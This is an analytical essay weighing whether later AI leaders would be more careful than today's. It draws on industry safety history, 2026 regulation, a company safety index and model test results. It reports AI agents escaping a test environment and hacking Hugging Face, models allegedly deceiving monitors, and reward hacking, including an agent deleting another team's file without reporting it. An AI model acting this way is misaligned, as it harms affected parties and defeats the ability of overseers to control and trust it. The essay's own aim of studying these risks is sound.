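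*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Soares, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The number of signatories is therefore poor evidence for the threshold argument, which some of them would surely reject. The Statement also does not rank Anthropic below its competitors. Its introduction accuses them of racing too, and singles out Anthropic for claiming to be different.

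A reputation for safety could increase the danger in at least two ways. It helps a company hire talented people who would otherwise refuse to work on frontier AI, and they make its models stronger. It can also soften opposition. Grace heard people argue against trying to slow AI down partly because AI developers are good friends of the safety community, and their friendship helps get safety taken seriously. People who reason like that will hesitate to criticise a company that employs their friends.

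Still, the talk is not simply marketing. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and children's safety but left out that threat. An executive who wanted only to advertise the power of his product would have had little reason to omit it. It seems more likely that he said what suited each audience. In any case, they argue, we can't tell whether the technology is dangerous from an executive's motives.

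In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed safety measures from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic a lot commercially. They included its support for a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular and its strict filters against help with biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures came at substantial cost, but he thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each one.

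The charge that Anthropic's caution is branding is hard to test, since a critic can describe almost any sacrifice as an investment in reputation. It is also less damaging than it sounds, because a company that holds back a dangerous model to protect its image has still held it back. If Anthropic is careful partly because it has presented itself to staff and investors as the careful company, a successor with no such image would have one less reason to be careful, and losing Anthropic would matter. How much it would matter depends on whether outsiders can tell real caution from the appearance of it. If they cannot, the company can keep its reputation without making the sacrifice.

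Bengio concludes that researchers who truly put safety first should leave the frontier companies. He does not condemn those who stay, and grants that they have far more information and resources than the public does. But he thinks safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Researchers who leave could go to LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero has no shareholders, so it avoids some of the incentives he blames, though its budget is tiny compared with Anthropic's.

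Bengio needs to recruit, so he has a stake in the advice. The advice is also risky if he underestimates how much safety staff achieve. The people most likely to follow it are those who care most about safety. If they do restrain their employers, their leaving would make today's leaders less careful within a year or two, long before a trailing company could overtake them.

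## The case that safety culture would improve with time

Someone can believe that today's leaders take far too little care and still expect the leaders of 2041 to take more. A later founder could be greedy or indifferent and still run a safer company if courts, inspectors, insurers and employees by then penalized carelessness. Airlines work roughly this way, and who founded an airline makes little difference to its passengers' safety.

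In the earlier example, where no developer's care changed over time, the leader's expected score for care was 5.8 out of 10 if AGI arrived in two years and 4.8 if it arrived in fifteen. If the extra thirteen years raised every developer's score by *g* points, the later leader's expected score would be 4.8 + *g*. If *g* is above 1, the later leader is more careful on average, even though the lead may have passed to a company that was less careful to begin with. The size of *g* depends on the pressures on companies to be safe, and other dangerous industries give some idea of how strong such pressures are.

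### Accidents that change minds

An accident is easier for a busy politician to believe than a written argument that AI could escape human control, which requires trusting a long chain of reasoning. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and later said that the world may have to pace AI development so that society can adapt. People had been publishing warnings for a decade by then. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, but two years later alarm over rogue AI led him to revive parts of it, including a "kill switch", according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

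Accidents at earlier AI companies would constrain later leaders, even those that had no accidents themselves. A new airline's planes have to carry flight recorders even if its founders know nothing about the crashes that led to the rule. In the same way, an AI company founded in 2035 would face tests and laws introduced after earlier incidents, and journalists whom those incidents had made suspicious.

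People can also draw the wrong lesson. AI agents that can break into a company's systems are alarming, but a general may mostly notice how useful they would be and want stronger ones sooner. A company that sees a rival disgraced may learn only to appear more careful.

### Law and liability

If a law covers every developer above a certain size, a smaller company will become subject to it as it grows into a leader, whatever its founders believe. The law also makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage, because a company that spends three months on compulsory tests doesn't fall behind a rival that has to do the same.

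Liability works through money. Suppose a precaution costs a company *B* and lowers the probability of an accident by Δ*p*, and the company would have to pay *L* if the accident happened. The precaution saves money on average if

$$B < \Delta p \times L$$

If a delay costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $50 billion accident by 5 percentage points, a company that expects to pay for the accident in full would save $2.5 billion in expected damages by waiting. It should therefore wait even if it is purely selfish.

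The argument from liability fails for AI takeover, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and after a takeover there would be no court to make it pay anything. Liability lowers the risk of takeover only where the precautions companies take against accidents they could be sued for also prevent takeover. Containment and monitoring seem likely to do both, but the slow work of finding out whether a well-behaved model has hidden aims seems less likely to.

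California law can also do little about a Chinese company with no business in the state, or about a secret project run by the US government.

### Research and professional norms

The field of AI safety is growing quickly, and a longer timeline gives it more years to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which has supplied many of the field's researchers and much of its money, has grown 10–25% a year. It thinks this growth could plausibly continue for another ten or twenty years. At those rates, the movement would be 21–56% larger after two years and 4 to 28 times its present size after fifteen.

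A later leader would benefit from this growth even without caring about it. Research can lower the alignment tax until a safety method is built into the standard tools and a company would have to make an effort to leave it out. The leader would also hire from a generation of engineers who had learned such methods as ordinary good practice. Norms work this way in older professions, where a structural engineer who approves a bridge without checking the loads can lose the licence to practise. AI engineers don't need a licence, so their norms still depend heavily on whether employers tolerate them.

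Some of the knowledge may also go out of date. Forethought suggests that today's approach could be unusually safe, because models first learn from human writing and so pick up a good understanding of human values. If current methods stall and AGI comes from a quite different approach, a later leader might inherit excellent tools designed for another kind of system.

### Customers, insurers and staff

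A bank that lets AI agents move money will want evidence from any supplier that the agents follow instructions. But customers judge the product they buy and never see the more powerful models that a company uses internally. They may also care more about speed than safety. Larkfield's largest customer, in the earlier example, was ready to sign with whichever company launched first.

Insurers can charge a careless AI company more or refuse to cover it. But they need a record of past losses to set a price, and no insurer could pay for the damage from an AI takeover. Their influence should grow as smaller accidents accumulate, but it will mostly push companies to prevent accidents of that kind.

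Employees may have more power than either, because good researchers are scarce and a new leader would have to recruit many of the same people as the old one. They can resign, talk to regulators or refuse to work on something. But this power may fade as AI does more of the work and companies depend on fewer people. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Employees may therefore have the least influence just before AGI arrives.

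### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power is the best example of an industry that reformed itself. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident caused no confirmed deaths but frightened the public. By the end of the year, the companies that owned US reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

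Nuclear reactor owners had a financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every owner has to help pay for a large accident at any other reactor. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, says the owners suddenly realised they were insuring each other. He credits the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) partly to its inspectors, who were experienced plant operators and knew where to look. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but a plant would find it almost impossible to get insurance without it. The owners also shared a less formal liability, since a second meltdown anywhere might have turned the public against every plant. Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this predicament, and describes the result as a transformation.

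INPO also uses embarrassment. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session each year in which INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of their plants from best to worst. An executive at the bottom has to sit among peers who know that his plant could cost them money.

US reactors had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980, and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. They produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and around 90% from the early 2000s. Output measures reliability more than safety, but a plant that keeps breaking down is rarely well run. Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, praise INPO's monitoring and strong incentives but count INPO as only one of several reasons for the nuclear sector's success.

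The government's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was another. Its power to shut down reactors made peer pressure work much better. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the owner had not fixed it. INPO's complaints helped to force out the company's top managers only after the regulator had shut the plant.

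### Airlines and chemical companies

Airlines show how far safety can improve. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that about one in 350,000 passengers boarding a commercial flight worldwide died between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 it was about one in 13.7 million, so flying had become roughly 39 times safer. The risk about halved every decade, even as new airlines appeared and famous old ones went bankrupt.

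Plane crashes happened often enough for airlines to learn from them. Each left wreckage and recordings, and usually led to an independent investigation whose findings every airline could read. Airlines also learned from near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, with some protection from punishment. Passenger deaths were terrible publicity for the whole industry, and regulators could ground unsafe planes.

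The chemical industry is a cautionary example. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) recounts that the industry's American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 because the public thought badly of the industry. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members of Responsible Care promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but at first nobody from outside checked whether they did, and the association did not punish members that fell short.

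In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, were improving more slowly on pollution than chemical companies that had not joined. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. In several later comparisons of individual plants, members' plants raised the toxicity of their air pollution by 7–9% relative to other plants, at a time when the average plant was cutting it by about 6% a year.

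Lenox lists three problems that programmes like this have to overcome. Dirty companies are keen to join because they have the most to gain from looking respectable. Members can do less than they promised because outsiders find it hard to tell. And a company that does nothing still benefits if the industry's reputation improves. All three problems could affect AI companies that sign voluntary commitments.

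Still, the chemical industry as a whole did become cleaner. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002), that the main causes were public pressure and greater efficiency. The industry answered his criticism by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. It had adopted some of what the original programme lacked, more than ten years after that programme began.

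### How safety cultures decay

NASA had some of the world's best engineers, public funding and no competitor selling cheaper shuttle flights. The night before it launched the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, warned that cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. NASA's managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and all seven astronauts died in the launch. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, because the damage seemed more acceptable each time a shuttle came home with it.

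After the Challenger disaster, NASA redesigned the seals, reorganised its safety staff and flew 87 missions without losing a crew. Then in February 2003 Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing another seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come loose many times before, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. They had also turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The investigators concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The two disasters were seventeen years apart, slightly longer than the late timeline considered here, so an organisation can learn from a fatal accident and still become careless again before AGI arrives.

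At Boeing, competition was more to blame. Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient airliner in 2010, and Boeing hurried to match it by putting larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. It added software to the new 737 MAX that could push the nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. Boeing had also promised one large customer, Southwest, a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down the changes. The US regulator had left much of the safety checking to Boeing's employees. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people, and the planes kept flying between the two.

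Boeing had lawyers, insurers, expert customers and a century of experience, so nearly every pressure in this case applied to it. Those pressures were not enough once its managers feared losing to Airbus. Yet both 737 MAX crashes fall in the safest period that Barnett measured. The industry could withstand the decline of one of its two largest manufacturers because regulators could ground the plane while other aircraft kept flying. If a single bad AI deployment can be enough for takeover, better average safety across the industry would not make up for one leader that behaved like Boeing.

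### Which conditions AI meets

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gave a talk at Stanford about why other industries might struggle to copy it. Nuclear power had a single accident that transformed it. Most utilities barely competed because they served their own regions. Their technology was essentially identical and they had few trade secrets to protect, so an inspector from one company could recognise everything in another's plant. Frontier AI companies compete fiercely, and much of what they know about training models is secret. Even if they wanted to cooperate, competition law could hinder them. Geoff Penington, who works at OpenAI, has said that antitrust problems would make a joint slowdown difficult.

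AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. A US reactor can run for more than forty years, which gives its operators time to learn its faults. AI companies replace their best models within months, so what engineers learn from one accident may not apply to the system that causes the next.

The AI industry has had repeated, survivable accidents to learn from. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face hack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Even if many were minor, few industries get so many chances to learn before anything irreversible happens.

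AI companies do not share liability the way reactor owners do. If OpenAI's agents damage a hospital, Google does not pay. The companies share a reputation to some extent, since an accident at one brings new rules for all, but this can also help a careful company's less careful rivals avoid notice. A legislature could copy the Price-Anderson Act and make every frontier developer contribute to the damages from an accident at any one of them, giving each a reason to want the others inspected. Until then, the most important condition for improvement is an enforcer, and governments have begun to supply one.

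### New laws and lawsuits

Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. A year later the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act covers followers as well as leaders. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply, and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but the Act binds both. The Act's main gap is that it mostly concerns models that companies put on the European market, while a takeover could begin with a model used only internally.

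California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025. The California Assembly's summary says that a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. A company can still rewrite its framework, but ignoring it is now illegal. An analysis for the California Assembly (2025) adds that developers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, and that the law protects employees who report certain dangers. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is about a millionth of Anthropic's value.

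In November 2026 a state report recommended much stronger rules for AI companies in California. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists baseline standards for every AI company, independent testing both during training and after release, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that the deadline for reporting most incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Companies will have a chance to weaken these recommendations, but Newsom has already signed two related bills. One sets up a framework for independent bodies that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. California is therefore starting with more provision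 for outside checks than Responsible Care, which began with none.

California is also using laws that are not specific to AI. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta argues that the company misled people about its safeguards and is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and hand over profits from the risky ones. OpenAI says that it takes the problem seriously, has published detailed reports on it, and is being singled out for something every major lab has found.

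OpenAI's reply may be true, but it would not reassure the other labs. If Bonta wins, every company with the same problem will know that it could be next, including companies that do not exist yet. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to users of its chatbot. In one case, the Florida Attorney General wants Altman to be personally liable, which might worry a founder who would treat a fine as a business cost. None of this has yet produced a judgment on the hack, and if California loses, companies will conclude that they are unlikely to be held liable.

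The federal government has acted faster and less predictably. *AISN #75*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the government restricted Claude Fable 5 within days of Anthropic releasing it on 9 June 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the suspension lasted several weeks and that officials also delayed the full release of an OpenAI model, with few rules and little transparency. The suspension shows that a government can stop a leading AI company, which was in doubt a few years ago. These interventions are weaker evidence of a safety culture, because companies cannot learn much from an enforcer whose rules they do not know, and the next administration may not want to enforce anything.

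### The Paris Call

International agreements are weaker still. On 9 November 2026, a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the text published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), frontier developers commit to building ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and sharing information about serious incidents. Policymakers promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

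The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six states and ten companies the day after the meeting. According to both, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call sets no common limits on risk, and a French safety group complained that it lacks enforcement power.

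The agreement resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in 1989. It contains good promises, has no penalties for breaking them, and gives a badge to any company that joins. Two of today's three leaders have joined, but Mistral is the only one of the main followers to do so. As evidence about later leaders, the agreement is useful mostly for its text, because a future treaty or law could turn the promise about shutdowns into a requirement. Chemical companies took more than a decade to accept outside verification, and AI companies might not have that long.

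### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hack, more than 1,200 employees of the AI companies asked for something stronger in a published statement. "Pacing the Frontier" warns that AI research done by AI could speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories want to make slowing down possible, since each company and country is under pressure not to do it alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

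Dario Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The most relevant signatory to the question of later leaders is Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Scott Alexander's example of a careless successor in 2022 was Facebook, and four years later the same company's chief scientist was asking for a way to slow AI down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reports a substantial number of other signatories from Meta, including two more senior people, but notes that xAI was conspicuously missing.

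Concern has therefore spread to at least one follower, though unevenly. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These figures are rough and leave out people who agreed but were afraid to sign, but they fit the view that a company's origins still matter, since Anthropic, which safety researchers founded, has by far the largest share.

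Signing the statement also commits nobody to give up anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. OpenAI did pause some training after the hack, but it did so separately from the statement. Nate Soares called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it still played down the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

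But the statement can support this case without showing that the signatories would make sacrifices. People who admit that competition stops them from slowing down are asking for a rule that would bind their competitors too, and it would also bind whoever came next. Mowshowitz said the statement noticeably raised his hopes, partly because he had not known it could win so much support. Voters may also be moving toward regulation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, which supports regulation, reported that the November 2026 midterm elections favoured candidates who also supported it.

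### A catastrophe without a warning

This argument depends on people surviving the accidents they learn from. Three Mile Island frightened the nuclear industry without destroying a city, and no plane crash has ended aviation. An AI takeover would be permanent, so if the first accident serious enough to prompt reform were a takeover, people could not write new safety rules afterward.

A longer timeline seems to help here. Suppose that accidents as influential as Three Mile Island happen in AI once every two years on average, and at random. The probability of having none in *T* years is

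$$P(\text{no warning}) = e^{-T/2}$$

which is 37% over two years and less than 0.1% over fifteen. The rate is invented, but almost any reasonable rate favours the longer period.

The calculation counts every accident as a useful lesson about takeover, which is doubtful if AGI is late because progress has stalled. The models of 2038 might then be much like those of 2028, with inspectors expert in their faults and accidents rare. If someone then found the idea needed for AGI, companies could go from familiar systems to ones capable of takeover within months, and the previous decade's lessons might not apply.

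Stronger systems may also give less warning. Bonta's complaint, which Boone quotes, says that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". When engineers train a model out of behaviour they have caught, they might remove the tendency or teach the model to hide it, and either would reduce recorded incidents. Airlines don't have this problem, because an engine can't deliberately hide a fault from inspectors.

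The defenders' best reply is that systems too weak to take over will probably misbehave first, and probably clumsily. The agents in July had serious hacking skills, yet Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped them by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. The intrusion was roughly the kind of survivable warning the defenders expect, and it led to lawsuits and new proposals within four months. But it was partly luck that the victim was a technology company that could defend itself.

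Time could even make people less worried. Some advocates of slowing AI have listed this as a possible downside of success, because people may stop listening if the doom they predict does not come. Each uneventful year would make their warnings seem less credible, even though the danger might be just as great. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they came to accept foam strikes on the space shuttle because earlier strikes had not destroyed one. Politicians would find it hard to keep paying for inspectors, and a new company could argue that its older rivals' precautions were baseless.

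Accidents counteract this by keeping the subject in the news. The case for improvement is therefore stronger if the next fifteen years bring regular failures that are alarming but limited. If such failures are rare, *g* could be close to zero or negative, and a less careful company could take the lead just as governments are relaxing the rules meant to restrain it.

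## Whether today's leaders are more careful than their rivals

The case for fearing later leaders depends on today's leaders being more careful than their most likely rivals. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

### A report card for nine companies

For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies. Five of the experts are professors who work on AI, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. The other two are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute's staff gave them evidence available up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmarks and news reports. The staff also sent each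 company 35 questions about practices that outsiders can't easily see. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

The experts graded six domains:

- Risk assessment: which dangers a company tests its models for, and whether outsiders check the results.
- Current harms: safety benchmarks, past incidents and military work.
- Safety frameworks: how specific and binding the company's framework is, if it has one.
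- Existential safety: plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability: the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing: openness about models, incidents and extreme risks, and the company's stance on proposed safety laws.

The overall score is the average of the six, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0. The Winter 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

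| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | – |

Today's three leaders took the top three places in both editions, and their scores barely changed. The average score of the five followers that the experts graded both times fell from about 1.08 to 0.84, although Meta's score rose. The gap between the two groups' averages therefore grew from about 1.3 points to 1.5. But the gap between the lowest leader and the highest follower shrank from 0.91 points to 0.69, because Meta, the top follower in the later edition, scored higher than xAI had as the top follower in the earlier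 one.

Two editions are weak evidence of a trend, and the panel changed between them, with two of the eight earlier experts leaving and one new one joining. Each expert decides how much weight to give the evidence within a domain, so a different panel could mark the same company differently. But a stricter panel would presumably have given the leaders lower marks too, and their marks hardly fell.

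The Future of Life Institute also raised the number of indicators, the items of evidence behind the grades, from 35 to 37. The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, are both in the current harms domain. They don't explain why the Chinese companies' totals fell, since Z.ai and Alibaba improved in that domain. All four followers whose totals fell scored lower in risk assessment, governance and information sharing, where grades depend heavily on what a company publishes. These companies may have become less careful, or they may have disclosed too little about their newer models. The institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice.

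The survey may also have affected the scores. Meta did not answer it in 2025 but did in 2026, and its score rose. xAI did the reverse, and its score fell. Answering is itself one of the indicators, and the answers give the experts evidence for other domains. The survey can't be the whole explanation, because Z.ai answered both times and its score still fell.

Existential safety is the domain closest to AI takeover, and every company did badly in it. In 2025 nobody scored above a D. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six failed. The experts thought even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy", and ranked them higher only because they had done more safety research and given more support to outside researchers. Publishing research needn't be a sacrifice, so the leaders' advantage in this domain is less reassuring than it looks from the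 grades.

Some of the leaders' other grades also don't reflect serious gaps in their safety work. All three got a C+ in risk assessment, but no company ran a trial to measure how much its flagship model would help people do serious harm, and hardly any had their tests independently reviewed. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use", which would have been too late to prevent a takeover that began inside the company.

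### What chief executives have said about extinction

In *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) collected remarks by the heads of large technology companies, most of whom dismiss the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". He compared people with this fear to someone in the 1800s worrying about plane crashes, and said that if people had put safety first, nobody would have built a plane. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told a journalist that AI was no different from the way microwaves work.

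The heads of the specialised AI companies have warned of catastrophe in a way that the heads of the richest technology companies have not. In January 2023 Sam Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". That October Dario Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%, counting misuse and conflict as well as loss of control. Lovely's companion essay, *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, uses this contrast to argue against the theory that such warnings are a sales technique. If the warnings were good for business, the heads of the richest technology companies would presumably make them too.

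Google DeepMind belongs to both groups. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has warned about extinction from AI. But the company is part of Google, whose co-founder Larry Page reportedly calls efforts to prevent extinction "speciesist" and sees superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution. In 2026 the index's experts found a similar division between Hassabis's public statements and Google's political conduct. One of them described that conduct as "largely uncooperative on policy".

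What executives say also changes with their circumstances. By November 2023 Altman was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that "it's going to be great". A year later Amodei said slowing down was the last thing anyone wanted to do. In September 2026 both called for a slowdown, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Lovely would bet that what founders said a decade ago, before they had investors and regulators to think about, is closest to what they believed at the time. That seems sensible, but a founder's sincere belief from 2015 is only modest evidence of what a much larger company will do in 2028.

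By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had endorsed the option of a pause, but the Future of Life Institute points out that they attached heavy conditions. Several rich AI companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together on identical terms that outsiders could verify, and nobody offered to stop first. The institute also reports that all three leaders, and Meta, had weakened earlier pledges to pause alone.

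Fear of extinction doesn't seem to be enough to make a company careful. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has warned about the danger for more than a decade, and in 2024 Lovely could find no other current head of a giant technology company who called AI an existential risk outright. Yet xAI is not near the top of the index, and in 2026 the index's experts found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. They also noticed a gap between what Musk says and what the company does. For example, Musk personally supported the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, but xAI is silent on most policy questions.

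Statements from the other followers are mixed. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute observed that Z.ai's leaders had spoken more explicitly about existential risk and DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about the dangers of frontier AI. Z.ai had also indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risk, but by the following summer it still had not published a safety framework, and the experts said that leaving the problem to the government amounted to "complete passivity". They thought Meta had begun to take extreme risks more seriously since its leadership changed, which fits with its chief scientist signing "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Mistral's leaders, by contrast, consistently played down the danger.

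### How the models behave

Companies control what they publish and what their executives say, so tests of the models themselves are a useful check. On 1 December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It includes a test for reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to get a good result without doing the job properly. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

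| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

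OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Four models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, cheated in 16.6–44.1% of runs. Z.ai and Moonshot made some of the worst of these, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). So the tracker's ranking roughly matches the index's for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Z.ai, though OpenAI and Anthropic swap places.

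Google DeepMind is the big exception. One of its models cheated more than any other model in the test, including Grok, while another cheated less than Claude Opus 5. The company's character can't have changed much between two models released within about a year of each other, so training methods and the effort put into a particular model seem to matter a lot too. Anthropic's cheating rate also fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so a follower might improve just as quickly if it tried.

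Cheating on a shared storage task is far less serious than taking over the world, but Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that small-scale cheating may be a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. Research that Anthropic published in August supports this. As Faisal recounts, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

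The ranking warrants some caution. The uncertainty ranges are wide (1.2–7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5). A very capable model may also cheat less because it can finish the task honestly, so a low score may partly reflect ability. And Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

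The ranking also depends on the hazard. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, Google's newest models were among the strongest. On EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, an index that draws on EU law and human rights rulings, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 70 out of 100, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 67 and two Grok models on 66 and 60. Both tests are less relevant to takeover than tests of reward hacking are. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which tracked risk over a year, found consistently low risk in the GPT and Claude families and a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk in Grok. In DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, the risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons rose early and then declined.

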